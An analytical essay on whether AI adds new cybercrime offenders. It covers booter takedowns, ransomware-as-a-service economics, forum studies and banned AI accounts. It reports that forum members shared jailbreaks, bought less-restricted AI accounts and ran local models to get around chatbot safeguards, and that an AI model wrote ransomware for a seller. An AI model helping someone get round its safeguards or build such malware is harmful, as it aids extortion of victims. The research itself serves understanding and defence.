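Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign. In 2017, the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the campaign, the US slope rose to 6.8, while the UK slope fell to −0.1. Attacks on British targets stayed flat until August, then jumped and began to grow again. Gamers mostly attack players in their own country, so attacks on British targets are a reasonable guide to what British customers were doing.

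Collier and colleagues infer that the earlier growth came from new customers rather than from existing customers attacking more often. Someone who already had an account would have little reason to search for a booter and see the advert. If the adverts stopped only newcomers, the number of attacks should level off rather than fall, and it did level off. This is one of the few attempts to separate growth in the number of cybercrime offenders from increased activity by existing ones without knowing who the offenders were.

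The evidence is also indirect. Four of ten operators in Hutchings and Clayton's survey said that most visitors reached their sites through search engines, so some regular customers may have seen the adverts too. The vDOS sentencing took place in Britain just as the campaign began, although the sentencing's effect there seems to have lasted only three weeks. Vu and colleagues report that similar adverts later had mixed short-term results in other European countries.

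### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022, the FBI, working with the British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in operation. On 5 May 2023 it seized another 13 domains, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which it had also targeted in December. The NCA also set up fake booters that let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law.

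Vu and colleagues hosted the page that visitors to the seized domains saw, and logged 20.7 million requests. They estimated traffic before the seizures, and traffic to other sites, using figures from the analytics company Similarweb. They measured attacks using two networks of honeypots, alerts from the security company Netscout, and the totals that 207 booters published about themselves.

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, usually under a nearly identical name, and half of those were back within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. But most customers did not follow. The replacement sites from the first wave drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals had.

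Attacks fell much less than visits. Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 20% to 40% worldwide after the first wave, for about six weeks at most. Their coefficients, which allow for trend and season, imply falls of 39% and 43% in the two honeypot networks, but only 16% in the comparable attacks that Netscout recorded. The second wave had no significant effect in any dataset.

Part of the first fall may have been seasonal. In one honeypot network, the estimated fall around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, was 37%, almost as large as the 39% a year later. The other network shows no significant fall in 2021. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate for the first wave as an upper bound on what the police achieved.

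### Were the customers weakly motivated?

A person who gives up because a website has moved, or because an advert says that attacks are illegal, probably had little desire to attack anyone. If most customers were like that, booters created many offenders who continued only while attacking was effortless. The same figures can be interpreted in other ways.

Some customers switched to another booter after the seizures. About a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them, and after the 2018 operation a surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market. But honeypots record attacks regardless of which booter sold them, so switching between reflection-based services doesn't change the total and can't explain the temporary falls in attacks. It could explain why attacks recovered. In 2023 the recovery came from a scattering of small new services, while the two largest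 booters, which police had not seized, grew no faster than before.

Switching to a different type of attack would be harder to detect, because honeypots record only reflected traffic. Booters probably made such a switch in 2019. From March of that year their own attack totals kept growing while the honeypot figures levelled off, and Collier and colleagues think operators were moving to botnets, networks of hijacked devices that send traffic directly. A switch does not explain the fall in late 2022, because Netscout also records direct attacks, and those did not rise to make up the difference.

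Takedowns also remove the product, so a fall in sales after a shop closes is weak evidence of how much its customers wanted to buy. The adverts are a better test of motivation because they left every booter working. But Collier and colleagues argue that the adverts kept new customers away by undermining a widespread belief that booting was harmless and effectively legal, not by making them weigh up the risk of arrest. Such a warning would do less to deter someone planning to extort a company, who knows that extortion is a crime.

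The most plausible explanation is that booters had many casual customers and a smaller group of committed ones. If the committed customers had always launched most of the attacks, that would explain why attacks recovered within weeks while visits to the returning sites stayed so low. This is a guess, because none of the datasets links attacks to individual customers. New customers could also have replaced those who left.

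Woollacott (2026), in *'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'*, similarly reports that police action has had an effect and that attacks may be becoming fewer but more intense, as attackers use huge botnets and hijacked cloud servers. *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post by some of the takedown study's researchers about their results, says that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals "alone would be a win". That change would undo much of the new-entrant effect, though each remaining attacker might do more damage.

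### What carries over to AI

Years before ChatGPT, anyone with $20 could rent a denial-of-service attack from a booter. AI can therefore create few new offenders of this kind, even if it writes excellent attack software. A beginner with such software would still have to find servers and reflectors, which a booter includes in the price. At least one unskilled operator has had AI write denial-of-service tools, but that person could already have rented an attack. A trial that gave its control group only a search engine would overstate what AI adds here, because a realistic baseline includes rented services.

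AI might help booter operators more than their customers. Managing servers is tedious, and some of the people who did it quit after the 2018 seizures because the work was no longer worth the risk. A model that maintained servers, replaced blocked attack methods and answered customers could let fewer people run more booters and rebuild them faster after a takedown. That would make operators more productive, but it could also let customers keep committing attacks when they would otherwise have lost access.

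Booters suggest what could happen if AI agents took over every technical step of offences that nobody yet sells as a finished service. Many people were willing to attack someone once they needed only a target and a few dollars. But booter attacks were unusually easy to sell. Customers did not have to collect a ransom or launder money, many thought the attacks were legal, and most attacks were over in minutes. A crime that demanded more of people would not necessarily attract as many.

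## Ransomware-as-a-service: divided work and the skill that remains

A booter's customer only has to choose a target and pay. A ransomware affiliate uses a developer's extortion software and splits the ransom with the developer, but still has to get into a company's network, take control of it and persuade the company to pay. Ransomware-as-a-service is therefore a case in which a market removes some of a crime's difficult steps but not others.

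### Who does what

*Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti ransomware group, describes the usual division of work. Operators, who typically earn a salary, write the ransomware, recruit affiliates and run two websites, one where victims pay and a "leak site" that names victims who don't. Affiliates move through the victim's network, copy its data and negotiate the ransom. According to *Ransomware Inc. The Business Model Behind LockBit's Millions* (Vojtáš, 2025), they either break in themselves or buy access from a broker.

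The affiliate usually keeps 80% of the ransom and the operator 20%, according to *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, an analysis of a leaked LockBit database by Gray, Manatova and colleagues. In most services the victim pays the operator, who passes on the affiliate's share, but LockBit let affiliates collect the money themselves and send the operator its 20%. Affiliates had little chance to cheat, because only LockBit's administrator could decrypt all the victim's files, and did so after the commission arrived.

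*Showing the Receipts* (2024), which traces ransom payments in cryptocurrency, found that the affiliate's share tends to rise with the size of the ransom. Some operators offer better terms to attract good affiliates. This suggests that capable intruders are harder to find than ransomware, although affiliates may also earn their share by doing most of the work on each attack.

LockBit's affiliates laundered their own share. Vojtáš found that they usually moved it on quickly, through further wallets or mixers, while most of LockBit's commission sat untouched. One affiliate, known as Christopher, sent about $265,000 to four cryptocurrency exchanges. Because so many people handle the money, investigators have no obvious place to intercept it. In *A Tale of Two Markets*, Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis (2022) collected records of 13,500 ransom payments worth $101 million. They found places to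 intercept payments fairly easily for "commodity" ransomware, the simpler kind that offenders use without a service behind them, but had more difficulty with ransomware-as-a-service.

### The skill an affiliate still needs

An affiliate does not have to write ransomware or run a payment site. LockBit's control panel built a Windows or Linux program after the affiliate filled in a form with details such as the victim's website and estimated revenue. Half of the affiliates who used this tool built their first program within about seven hours of getting an account. In September 2022 someone leaked LockBit's building tool, and after that offenders could use the ransomware without becoming affiliates.

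Taking control of the victim's network is much harder to automate with a form. Every network is different, and the intruder has to find the administrator accounts, the valuable data and the backups without being detected. In the leaked database, only 156 of the 1,183 programs that affiliates built seem to have reached a victim. Gray and colleagues take this as a sign that few affiliates had the necessary technical skill. The true failure rate is probably lower, since affiliates often built several versions for the same victim and others as tests.

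In *Ransomware*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues studied 353 attacks that organisations reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and mid-2022. Only 6% of victims who could restore everything from backups paid the ransom, compared with 48% of those whose backups were unusable after the attack. An intruder with enough control over a network to find and destroy the backups therefore probably has a much better chance of being paid, though the two groups of victims may have differed in other ways.

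Some services do not require affiliates to explore a network. A type of ransomware called eCh0raix encrypts a single storage device and leaves a note with a fixed price, so the affiliate does not have to negotiate a ransom either. In the Dutch cases, its average demand was €750, compared with €6.6 million for Conti. Conti's victims were also much bigger, with a median yearly revenue of €31 million against €0.6 million. Their size may explain part of the difference in demands, but an offender who cannot move through a large network has little prospect of extorting a large company.

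Negotiation takes a different skill. The affiliate has to guess what the victim can afford, make a credible threat and answer objections, sometimes from a professional negotiator. LockBit helped by opening each chat with a standard message. Its administrator also decrypted a few files when a victim wanted proof that decryption worked, often after several hours' delay. In the Dutch police's experience, longer negotiations can lead to a lower ransom. Of the 81 LockBit victims who discussed a demand in the leaked records, 18 paid.

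### LockBit's affiliates

Two sets of records show how far LockBit's affiliates got. In February 2024 an international police operation took over the group's systems, and the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* gives figures for the affiliates found there. After LockBit rebuilt, a hacker broke into its new panel in May 2025 and published the database, which covers December 2024 to April 2025.

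| Affiliates who | Up to February 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | 194 | 75 |
| Built ransomware for an attack | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Apparently received a ransom | 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

In both periods, about three quarters of affiliates built ransomware, which took little more than filling in the form. The periods differed more at the later steps. Of the affiliates who built ransomware, 80% in the first period and 65% in the second negotiated with a victim. Of those who negotiated, 67% in the first period and 29% in the second received money.

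The second group had only about four months, so some of its members may have been paid later. Gray and colleagues describe a steeper fall in the payment rate, from 54% to 11.5%, but the first figure appears to be a share of affiliates and the second a share of victims.

LockBit became easier to join between the two periods. In January 2020 its administrator announced on a forum that the group wanted good affiliates rather than many. According to the National Crime Agency, affiliates in the first period paid thousands to join. By December 2024 the fee was $777, the group did not vet applicants, and an advert promised recruits they could start in five minutes.

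Gray and colleagues suggest that LockBit lowered the fee to attract less experienced people after the police operation had driven away its best-known affiliates. The panel generated almost 3,700 invitations but had only 75 users. Together they collected about $2.5 million, including $2.1 million from one victim.

The result may not show what usually happens when a ransomware service admits beginners, because conditions were unusually bad. Police had exposed LockBit's administrator, and Britain, the US and Australia had sanctioned him. Victims also had reason to doubt that paying would get their files back.

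Some affiliates had worked in ransomware before. Security Blue Team's *Understanding the LockBit Ransomware Breach* quotes one who told a victim about switching from RansomHub, a rival service, when it closed. Others were still moving ransom money they had collected before the new panel opened. Most affiliates left no trace of paying the $777 fee in Bitcoin. Some paid in a currency that investigators cannot trace, and LockBit may have waived the fee for others, perhaps because it already knew them.

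### How much each affiliate does

The seized records also show that affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024 and drew at least 2,110 victims into some negotiation. Affiliates who negotiated at all averaged about 18 negotiations each.

One LockBit affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022. LockBit apologised and announced that it had expelled the attacker, but the same person went on to build 127 attacks and negotiate with 50 victims. Those 127 attacks are nearly three times the average, but less than 2% of all the attacks built. It is unclear from the published figures whether anyone built more.

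Murray and colleagues estimate that an affiliate carries out roughly three to six successful attacks a year. They reached one estimate by dividing RansomHub's monthly attacks by LockBit's number of affiliates, assuming the two services were about the same size. They based another on two LockBit affiliates who each carried out at least 12 attacks, one over two years and the other over three.

None of these figures can show a productivity effect, because nobody knows how many attacks the same people carried out before they joined.

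### Counting groups

Security companies publish counts of ransomware groups several times a year, and a rising count can look like evidence of new offenders. Most of these counts come from leak sites. *Examining the activities and careers of ransomware criminal groups* (Whelan, Bright and colleagues, 2025) uses leak-site data on 865 attacks on organisations in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The security company Check Point tracks leak sites worldwide and reports its figures in Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* and *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*.

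| Period | Source | Groups | Victims | Victims per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Whelan and colleagues | 19 | 218 | 11.5 |
| 2021 | Whelan and colleagues | 38 | 338 | 8.9 |
| 2022 | Whelan and colleagues | 42 | 309 | 7.4 |
| July to September 2025 | Check Point Research | over 85 | 1,592 | about 19 |
| January to March 2026 | Check Point Research | over 70 | 2,122 | about 30 |

(The two sources cover different countries and lengths of time, so only rows from the same source are comparable.)

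Between 2020 and 2022, the number of groups more than doubled and the number of attacks rose by 42%, so attacks per group fell by 36%. The growth in groups is not clear evidence of new offenders, because a group is a brand rather than a person, and brands change. The three most active names of 2022, which account for 29% of that year's attacks, had no attacks in the 2021 data. LockBit 3.0 was a new version of an existing service. Karakurt reportedly had close ties to Conti, which shut down in 2022, and ALPHV allegedly had links to an older group called DarkSide.

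Check Point's figures for 2025 and 2026 show the opposite, with fewer groups and more victims per group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Victim Numbers Rise, Despite Drop in Active Extortion Groups* reports similar findings from ReliaQuest for the last quarter of 2025. But Black Kite's *Threat Actors Surge* counts 96 active groups in 2025, 127 in March 2026 and 146 in June, with 61 new ones in the year to March. The companies disagree on whether the number of groups was rising or falling, probably because they use different rules for counting a group as active.

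They do agree that the number of victims has risen. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports a record 2,627 claimed attacks for July to September 2026. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) reports almost 3,000 for the same quarter.

The share of victims claimed by the biggest groups has fallen over the longer term. The top ten had 71% of victims in early 2025 and 56% by that autumn, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the top ten had less than half in the third quarter of 2026. The Hacker News notes that former affiliates run many of the new groups, so a more scattered market doesn't necessarily mean that newcomers are setting up on their own.

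Experienced offenders can operate under a new group name, as those behind The Gentlemen probably did. The group's leak site opened in September 2025 with 32 victims on a single day, according to GuidePoint Security's *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025). Beginners are unlikely to have attacked that many organisations before the group was known. By early 2026 it was the third most active group in the world.

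The count can also miss real newcomers, because a service that recruits 100 beginners is still one group.

Victim counts are flawed too, because leak sites mostly list victims who have refused to pay. LockBit's site listed only 39 organisations in the months when the group's leaked panel recorded 118 victims. Groups also exaggerate their attacks. After the police operation, LockBit relisted old victims and took credit for attacks that used other groups' ransomware.

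### New people or busier intruders?

Ransomware services may have brought new people into ransomware by removing some of the work. Someone who could take over a company's network but could not write ransomware might once have sold the access or the stolen data. A service lets that person extort the company directly. *Showing the Receipts* describes a shift from a fairly small number of operators, who hit individual devices largely at random, to larger operations that tailor their attacks to the victim.

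Up to 114 of the 194 affiliates in LockBit's seized records never received a ransom. That is roughly what one would expect if a cheap, simple service had attracted people who lacked the skill to use it. These affiliates may still have done serious damage, because encrypting a company's files harms it whether or not it pays.

But there is evidence that affiliates already knew how to break into networks. They bring the hardest skill with them, keep most of the money and move to another service when theirs closes. The service may mainly save them time, since an intruder who no longer has to maintain software and payment sites can move on to the next victim sooner.

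The Dutch police data fit this account somewhat better. Meurs and colleagues tested which features of an attack predicted the ransom demand, whether the victim paid and the victim's total loss. They accounted for factors such as the victim's revenue and industry. Attackers who used a service or worked with other criminal groups made larger demands and caused larger losses, but their victims were no more likely to pay. If services had mainly attracted beginners, we would expect smaller demands.

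The finding is too weak to settle the question. In 51% of cases, the researchers did not know whether the attackers had used a service, and they filled the gaps with statistical estimates. The data cannot show whether using a service made attackers more ambitious or whether attackers who were already ambitious chose to use one. Victims who paid may also have been less willing to go to the police.

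Ransomware services probably led people who could already hack to commit more serious crimes and also made them more productive. For a skilled intruder who had never been able to extort a company, the first attack through a service was an escalation, and later ones were gains in productivity. There is much less evidence that services turned people without hacking skills into successful extortionists, except perhaps with simple products such as eCh0raix.

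### A seller who relied on AI to write ransomware

Ransomware developers used to need more programming skill than their affiliates. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a seller based in Britain who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had written much of the ransomware, and the seller seemed unable to program the encryption or fix faults without Claude's help.

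The ransomware cost $400, or $800 with a web console for managing victims. A separate tool that hides programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller advertised the products as being for education and research only.

If Anthropic is right about the seller's abilities, AI created a new supplier by enabling someone to produce and sell ransomware they could not have written before. Anthropic judged those abilities from how the seller used Claude. A competent programmer might also leave most of the work to an AI model, but Anthropic found that the seller could not get complex parts to work alone. Anthropic does not report that the seller attacked anyone.

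The product made less difference to buyers, who could already rent ransomware or use the leaked LockBit tool. They still had to carry out every other step of the attack.

The $800 kit could save buyers money. A LockBit affiliate paid $777 to join and then 20% of every ransom, so the kit, which had a fixed price, was cheaper for anyone who collected more than about $115 in total ransoms. But its buyers did without a known brand and an administrator who could reassure victims by decrypting sample files.

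Someone who sells a kit outright for a fixed price also has little reason to turn beginners away, since a buyer who fails pays the same as one who succeeds. By contrast, LockBit needed affiliates who could make victims pay, because it earned about $466,000 in commission from the ransoms in the leaked records but only about $9,000 in traceable joining fees.

Nobody has shown that beginners, or anyone else, used this kit in an attack. Anthropic calls the ransomware capable and says the seller was marketing it successfully, but gives no number of sales, buyers or victims. It banned the seller's account and added ways to detect people using its models to write malware.

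## What cybercrime forums show about AI use, 2022 to 2025

The British ransomware seller advertised on criminal forums, where people also swap methods, ask for help and complain about what doesn't work. If AI were turning beginners into capable offenders, some of them would probably mention it there. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for such posts and found hardly any. They released the study in March 2026 and later added posts from the first half of that year. (Collier and Thomas had also worked on the booter studies.)

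### The threads

The posts come from CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre database of more than 100 million posts from forums on hacking, fraud, game cheating and easy ways to make money. The researchers searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread with at least one matching post. They then dropped threads from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, which left 97,895 threads from then until 10 December 2025.

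Many of these threads have little to do with AI. The search first returned 808,526 threads, most of them older than ChatGPT, so search terms such as "model" evidently matched many unrelated discussions. The 100 million posts mentioned in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* are the whole database that was searched.

The researchers used a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar meanings, because there were too many threads to read. It found 122 topics, and the 11 about AI never had more than 100 threads a month. This is probably an undercount because the program leaves out threads it cannot assign to a topic, including 43.7% of those on six forum boards devoted to AI.

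The researchers also read 3,203 threads by hand. They drew 300 at random from across the forums and the period, took another 300 from across the topics, and used an AI model, gpt-oss-20b, to pick the other 2,603. The model had sorted all 97,895 threads into five categories, including one for people who said that AI had helped them overcome a barrier. It put 106 threads in that category. A reliable count of those people would have been useful evidence of new entrants, but Hughes and colleagues found that the model's choice of category was almost always wrong. They could use it only to find relevant threads, and about one in five of those it picked were unrelated.

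The model also disproportionately selected long discussions of vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI model in ordinary language and accepting the code with little thought for how it works. In the random samples, other uses of AI were far more common, and some were missing from the model's selection. The findings therefore rest on two researchers' judgement of what they read, and the study gives no figure for how many beginners tried AI or succeeded with it.

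### Who benefited

AI saved time for people who could already program. One forum member spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading emails without success before ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. Most such success stories came from day jobs and hobbies. When members used AI on criminal software, it mostly helped with the ordinary programming. In posts up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new security flaw or make malware harder to detect. One member posted a method for getting malware past Windows Defender with the Chinese model DeepSeek, but another dismissed it, saying a threat analyst could deal with such malware quickly.

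Beginners got much less out of AI. Several forum members pointed out that when code fails, someone who cannot read it does not know which part broke or what to ask for next. Beginners also gained little from a chatbot's untested scripts because forums are full of tested, ready-made ones, which developers sell, or give away once they have become less effective.

Chatbots built for crime, such as WormGPT and its imitators, also disappointed users, who complained that the chatbots could not produce working code without expert guidance. Sellers advertised them as free of safeguards, and often as trained on hacking material. Most of the talk about them consisted of requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. The apparent developers of one well-known product withdrew it and admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot based on a model anyone could download. They added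 that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, would get the same or better results from ChatGPT.

### Where AI caught on

Criminals adopted AI most readily for work they had already automated. One example is search spam, in which people create web pages, push them up Google's rankings and collect the advertising money. One forum member explained how to copy a directory of local doctors and have a model turn each entry into sentences, so that Google would not rank the pages lower for having too little content.

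Search spammers were partly making up for lost income. From 2024 they complained that visits were falling because Google had begun to answer searches with its own AI summaries and many people were asking chatbots instead. They responded by producing more pages, but each page earned less, so their total income may not have risen. This fits Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl's argument in *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that cybercriminals typically innovate when a source of income closes, not when a new technology appears.

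Operators of social media bots used AI to make their accounts more humanlike and harder for platforms to detect. One eWhoring fraudster, who sold sexual content under a false identity, used a deepfaked face and a cloned voice, as well as live deepfake video for customers who demanded proof. But others reported that customers had become more suspicious or had turned to companion chatbots. One member estimated that if 5,000 people on the forum tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

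These are mostly productivity effects, since the schemes already existed and many of the people running them were experienced. Even in these schemes, users had to edit text, manage accounts and avoid bans.

Booter operators showed almost no interest in handing their server work to AI agents. Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI services that would run booters, manage networks of hijacked computers or launder money.

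### Two scenarios

Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two imagined futures. In the more dramatic one, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex" after the *Ghost in the Shell* anime series, AI agents do nearly all the work of a criminal service, and one person can run what used to take a gang. This could bring in people who had been unable to assemble a gang, make existing operators more productive, or both.

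In the milder scenario, called "vibercrime", coding assistants make it easier to get started in cybercrime. More beginners enter and sell shoddy products they do not understand, and skilled programmers get modestly more done. The business of cybercrime otherwise stays much the same.

The researchers see traces of both, but conclude that even vibercrime may overstate what had happened by the end of 2025, mainly because a lack of programming skill was not what kept most people out. Few cybercriminals write much code, because they can buy or copy it, and running a criminal business takes more administration than programming. The market had therefore already reduced the need for coding skill before AI reduced it further, and beginners still needed some skill to benefit from AI.

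This argument is convincing for booters and simple frauds, but less so for ransomware, because an agent that could take over a company's network would remove a barrier that the market had not removed.

### Company and status

Hughes and colleagues also doubt that a chatbot can replace the way people usually get into cybercrime. Beginners, or "skids", join a forum, use other people's tools before they understand them, and pick up skills and attitudes from more experienced members, a process criminologists call social learning. They want friends and a reputation as well as knowledge.

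Forum members' reactions to AI fit this account. Some were irritated by chatbot-written posts and said they came to the forum to talk to people. Others argued about whether a hacker who relies on AI deserves respect. Some thought relying on it was lazy, while others said only someone with real skill could use it well. Hughes and colleagues think much of the excitement about criminal chatbots was social, in that people enjoyed trying them and talking about them, just as beginners have long enjoyed installing hacking software they hardly use.

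If people are drawn into cybercrime partly by the company and status that forums offer, a model that explains hacking perfectly would create fewer offenders than its knowledge suggests, because it offers neither. But forum members are a biased sample on this point, because someone who prefers to learn alone has no reason to post and could now ask a chatbot instead. Some offenders don't need a community at all, such as the many booter customers who bought a few attacks and left. The argument also assumes that offenders have to learn the skills themselves, so it is weaker if an AI agent carries out a step that its user never learns.

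AI may even weaken forums as a route into crime. Members complained of falling traffic and floods of chatbot-written posts. Some forums added their own chatbots to revive interest, but members were sceptical. Beginners who find nobody worth talking to may leave before they learn anything.

### Safeguards slow beginners down

Early in the period, forum members shared jailbreaks for the main chatbots with some success. From late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many switched to models they could run on their own computers, whose safeguards no company can update. These models were slower and less capable, and needed powerful hardware. The same data include people selling fake nude images, which suggests that safeguards had some effect, since the customers apparently could not get a chatbot to make them.

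Safeguards probably hinder beginners more than experts. A beginner has to ask the AI for a complete malicious program, while an expert who is writing one can get help with ordinary bugs without a jailbreak.

ReliaQuest, a security company, describes the same move to weaker models in its 2026 forum review, *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*. One Russian-speaking user complained that restrictions on GPT models had made them unusable. ReliaQuest concludes that imperfect safeguards can still be worthwhile, because weaker models give criminals worse results.

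Some beginners may be able to get past AI safeguards without any skill by buying accounts with fewer restrictions. AI companies offer such accounts to vetted security teams, and ReliaQuest found a forum user selling them for $140, rising to $600. Another user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest could not confirm that the accounts were real.

None of this measures how much crime the safeguards prevented. A beginner whom a chatbot refuses can still download an old script.

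### How much silence can show

Hughes and colleagues rely heavily on what people did not post, but offenders who have found a profitable use for AI may keep it to themselves. One forum member said the few people who make good money online do the same. The forums in the study are open to anyone, so they reveal little about state hackers, invitation-only groups or most organised crime. Some communities may also have moved to Discord or Telegram.

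Beginners leave few traces even on open forums. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum, and grouped them into six stages of fraud. About 91% of users took part in only one or two stages. Half of these users wrote no more than two posts or comments, and their activity typically lasted less than a day. If some of them later used AI successfully, the forum would not show it.

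Hughes and colleagues reply that when cybercriminals find something that works, others soon sell tools, guides and support for it, and they would have expected a similar market for AI by now. They add that anyone who could show that AI had turned them into a hacker would gain status and customers by saying so. They also argue that if AI had transformed crime on other platforms, some of the methods should have spread to the forums.

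They also point out that members did talk about AI where it made a difference, as in search spam. This is their best reply, because it shows their method can detect successful adoption. But search spammers risk little by sharing their methods, whereas someone who has just broken into a company has good reason to keep quiet.

A fall in discussion is also hard to interpret. Threads about AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which the researchers think may be because people had worked out what to do and stopped asking. Talk of criminal chatbots has also declined since early 2024, which they attribute to disappointment. Having read the threads, they had grounds for interpreting the two declines differently, but they could not have done so from post counts alone.

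The study is therefore fairly good evidence that AI did not produce a wave of newly capable beginners on these forums before 2026. It provides much weaker evidence about beginners who never posted, and little about professional groups.

### Later forum research

For their update, Hughes and colleagues collected 175,290 threads from November 2022 to 10 July 2026 and read 575 by hand. They found that forum members began using Claude for programming on a large scale in January 2026, mostly for the ordinary parts of criminal software. Beginners complained that they still needed expertise to get useful results. Others announced projects they had finished with AI's help, then found they could not make money from them. Members used agents mainly for dull administrative work and for running bots. The researchers now describe AI as intensifying the existing trade in criminal services. Attackers' own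 AI sessions are more direct evidence of what a beginner can do, and investigators recovered some of these in 2026.

Hughes and colleagues cite an analysis of 160 threads by Benoît Dupont, Chad Whelan and Serge-Olivier Paquette (February 2026), who also found that hackers mostly tried to jailbreak or adapt mainstream models and had little success with custom-made criminal ones.

Sundriyal and colleagues searched 373,024 posts and comments on the forum Dread, from February 2018 to January 2026, for AI-related terms. Only 1,102 (0.3%) contained one, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. Eight were in the communities for attacking banks and laundering money. These two communities are small, but they would have had about 25 if they had mentioned AI as often as the other fraud communities. This fits the expectation that AI helps least with the final steps of a crime, although mentioning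 AI is not the same as using it. Sundriyal and colleagues say their results temper the idea that AI is opening cybercrime to everyone. They cannot tell whether members of these communities find AI of little use in the later stages, have not yet adopted it there, or do not discuss it.

Security companies describe a more active market. ReliaQuest found forum users selling jailbreaks, discounted AI accounts and face-swapping software, as well as custom AI systems for $1,500 to more than $8,000. One user who wanted help building an AI call centre received many offers. Hughes and colleagues said this kind of secondary market would be a sign of real change, though much of it serves fraud. ReliaQuest agrees with them that few criminals build their own AI hacking tools.

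Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web, citing Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon. More significantly, Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. The tool runs on stolen access keys, so the victims of the theft pay for the AI. Discussion of AI agents also rose by 67%. Hughes and colleagues had found no serious hacking tool with built-in AI in their data, which run to the end of 2025. A product on sale does not prove that its buyers succeed, as the criminal chatbots showed, but the absence of such products can no longer be cited as evidence that little has changed.

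### Lost jobs and easier targets

AI could also add offenders without helping anyone commit a crime. From mid-2025, forum members worried more and more about losing programming work to AI. One freelance web developer could no longer find clients because so many people were selling vibe-coded websites. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports similar fears on forums analysed by the security company Sophos. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's most important effect on cybercrime may turn out to be pushing unemployed programmers into it. These programmers would be new offenders, but they do not fit the new-entrant effect, because they already had the skills and lacked only a reason to use them for crime.

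AI may also make targets easier to attack. In the University of Strathclyde's *AI has yet to transform cybercrime*, Thomas calls the rapid adoption of poorly secured AI systems a more immediate risk than criminals' own use of AI. Attacks on these systems would resemble the Kia thefts, where teenagers could steal cars because the manufacturer had left out a part. Forum members had discussed such targets only a little by the end of 2025, mainly badly built vibe-coded websites.

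## What 832 banned accounts show about skill and risk

Forum posts show only what people choose to write about AI, but the companies that run the models can see what people ask for. Anthropic says the cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are not typical, so figures for hundreds of accounts are a useful check on them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The press took the study as evidence about newcomers, for example in Help Net Security's article *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

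### How the scoring works

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a system or avoiding detection, and hundreds of techniques for achieving them. Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques in it to the catalogue. They recorded 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. An observation could be a program Claude helped to write or an action Claude carried out itself.

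They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | A model capable of the harm requested, and an interface that lets it act |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential damage |

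Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them because they also want to flag cases where one is missing, such as someone who has built working malware but has no known victim. Their score therefore measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

Adding the parts also hides the difference between a new offender and a more productive one. For example, a skilled intruder who needs little help might get 30 points for threat, 10 for vulnerability and 10 for impact, while a clumsy beginner who leaves everything to Claude might get 10, 30 and 10, so both would score 50.

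### Mostly preparation

Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks:

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools, mainly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 56% |
| Disabling or evading security software | 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

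Offenders could already buy or rent a substitute for most of these steps in the ransomware script. "Developing tools" also includes software for managing many online accounts automatically, which bot operators had long used. Ransomware services left the step of taking control of a company's network to the affiliate. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, the part of that step in which an intruder goes from one computer to others. The owners of those accounts may have been the only ones who got that far, or the others may have managed without help or used a different model.

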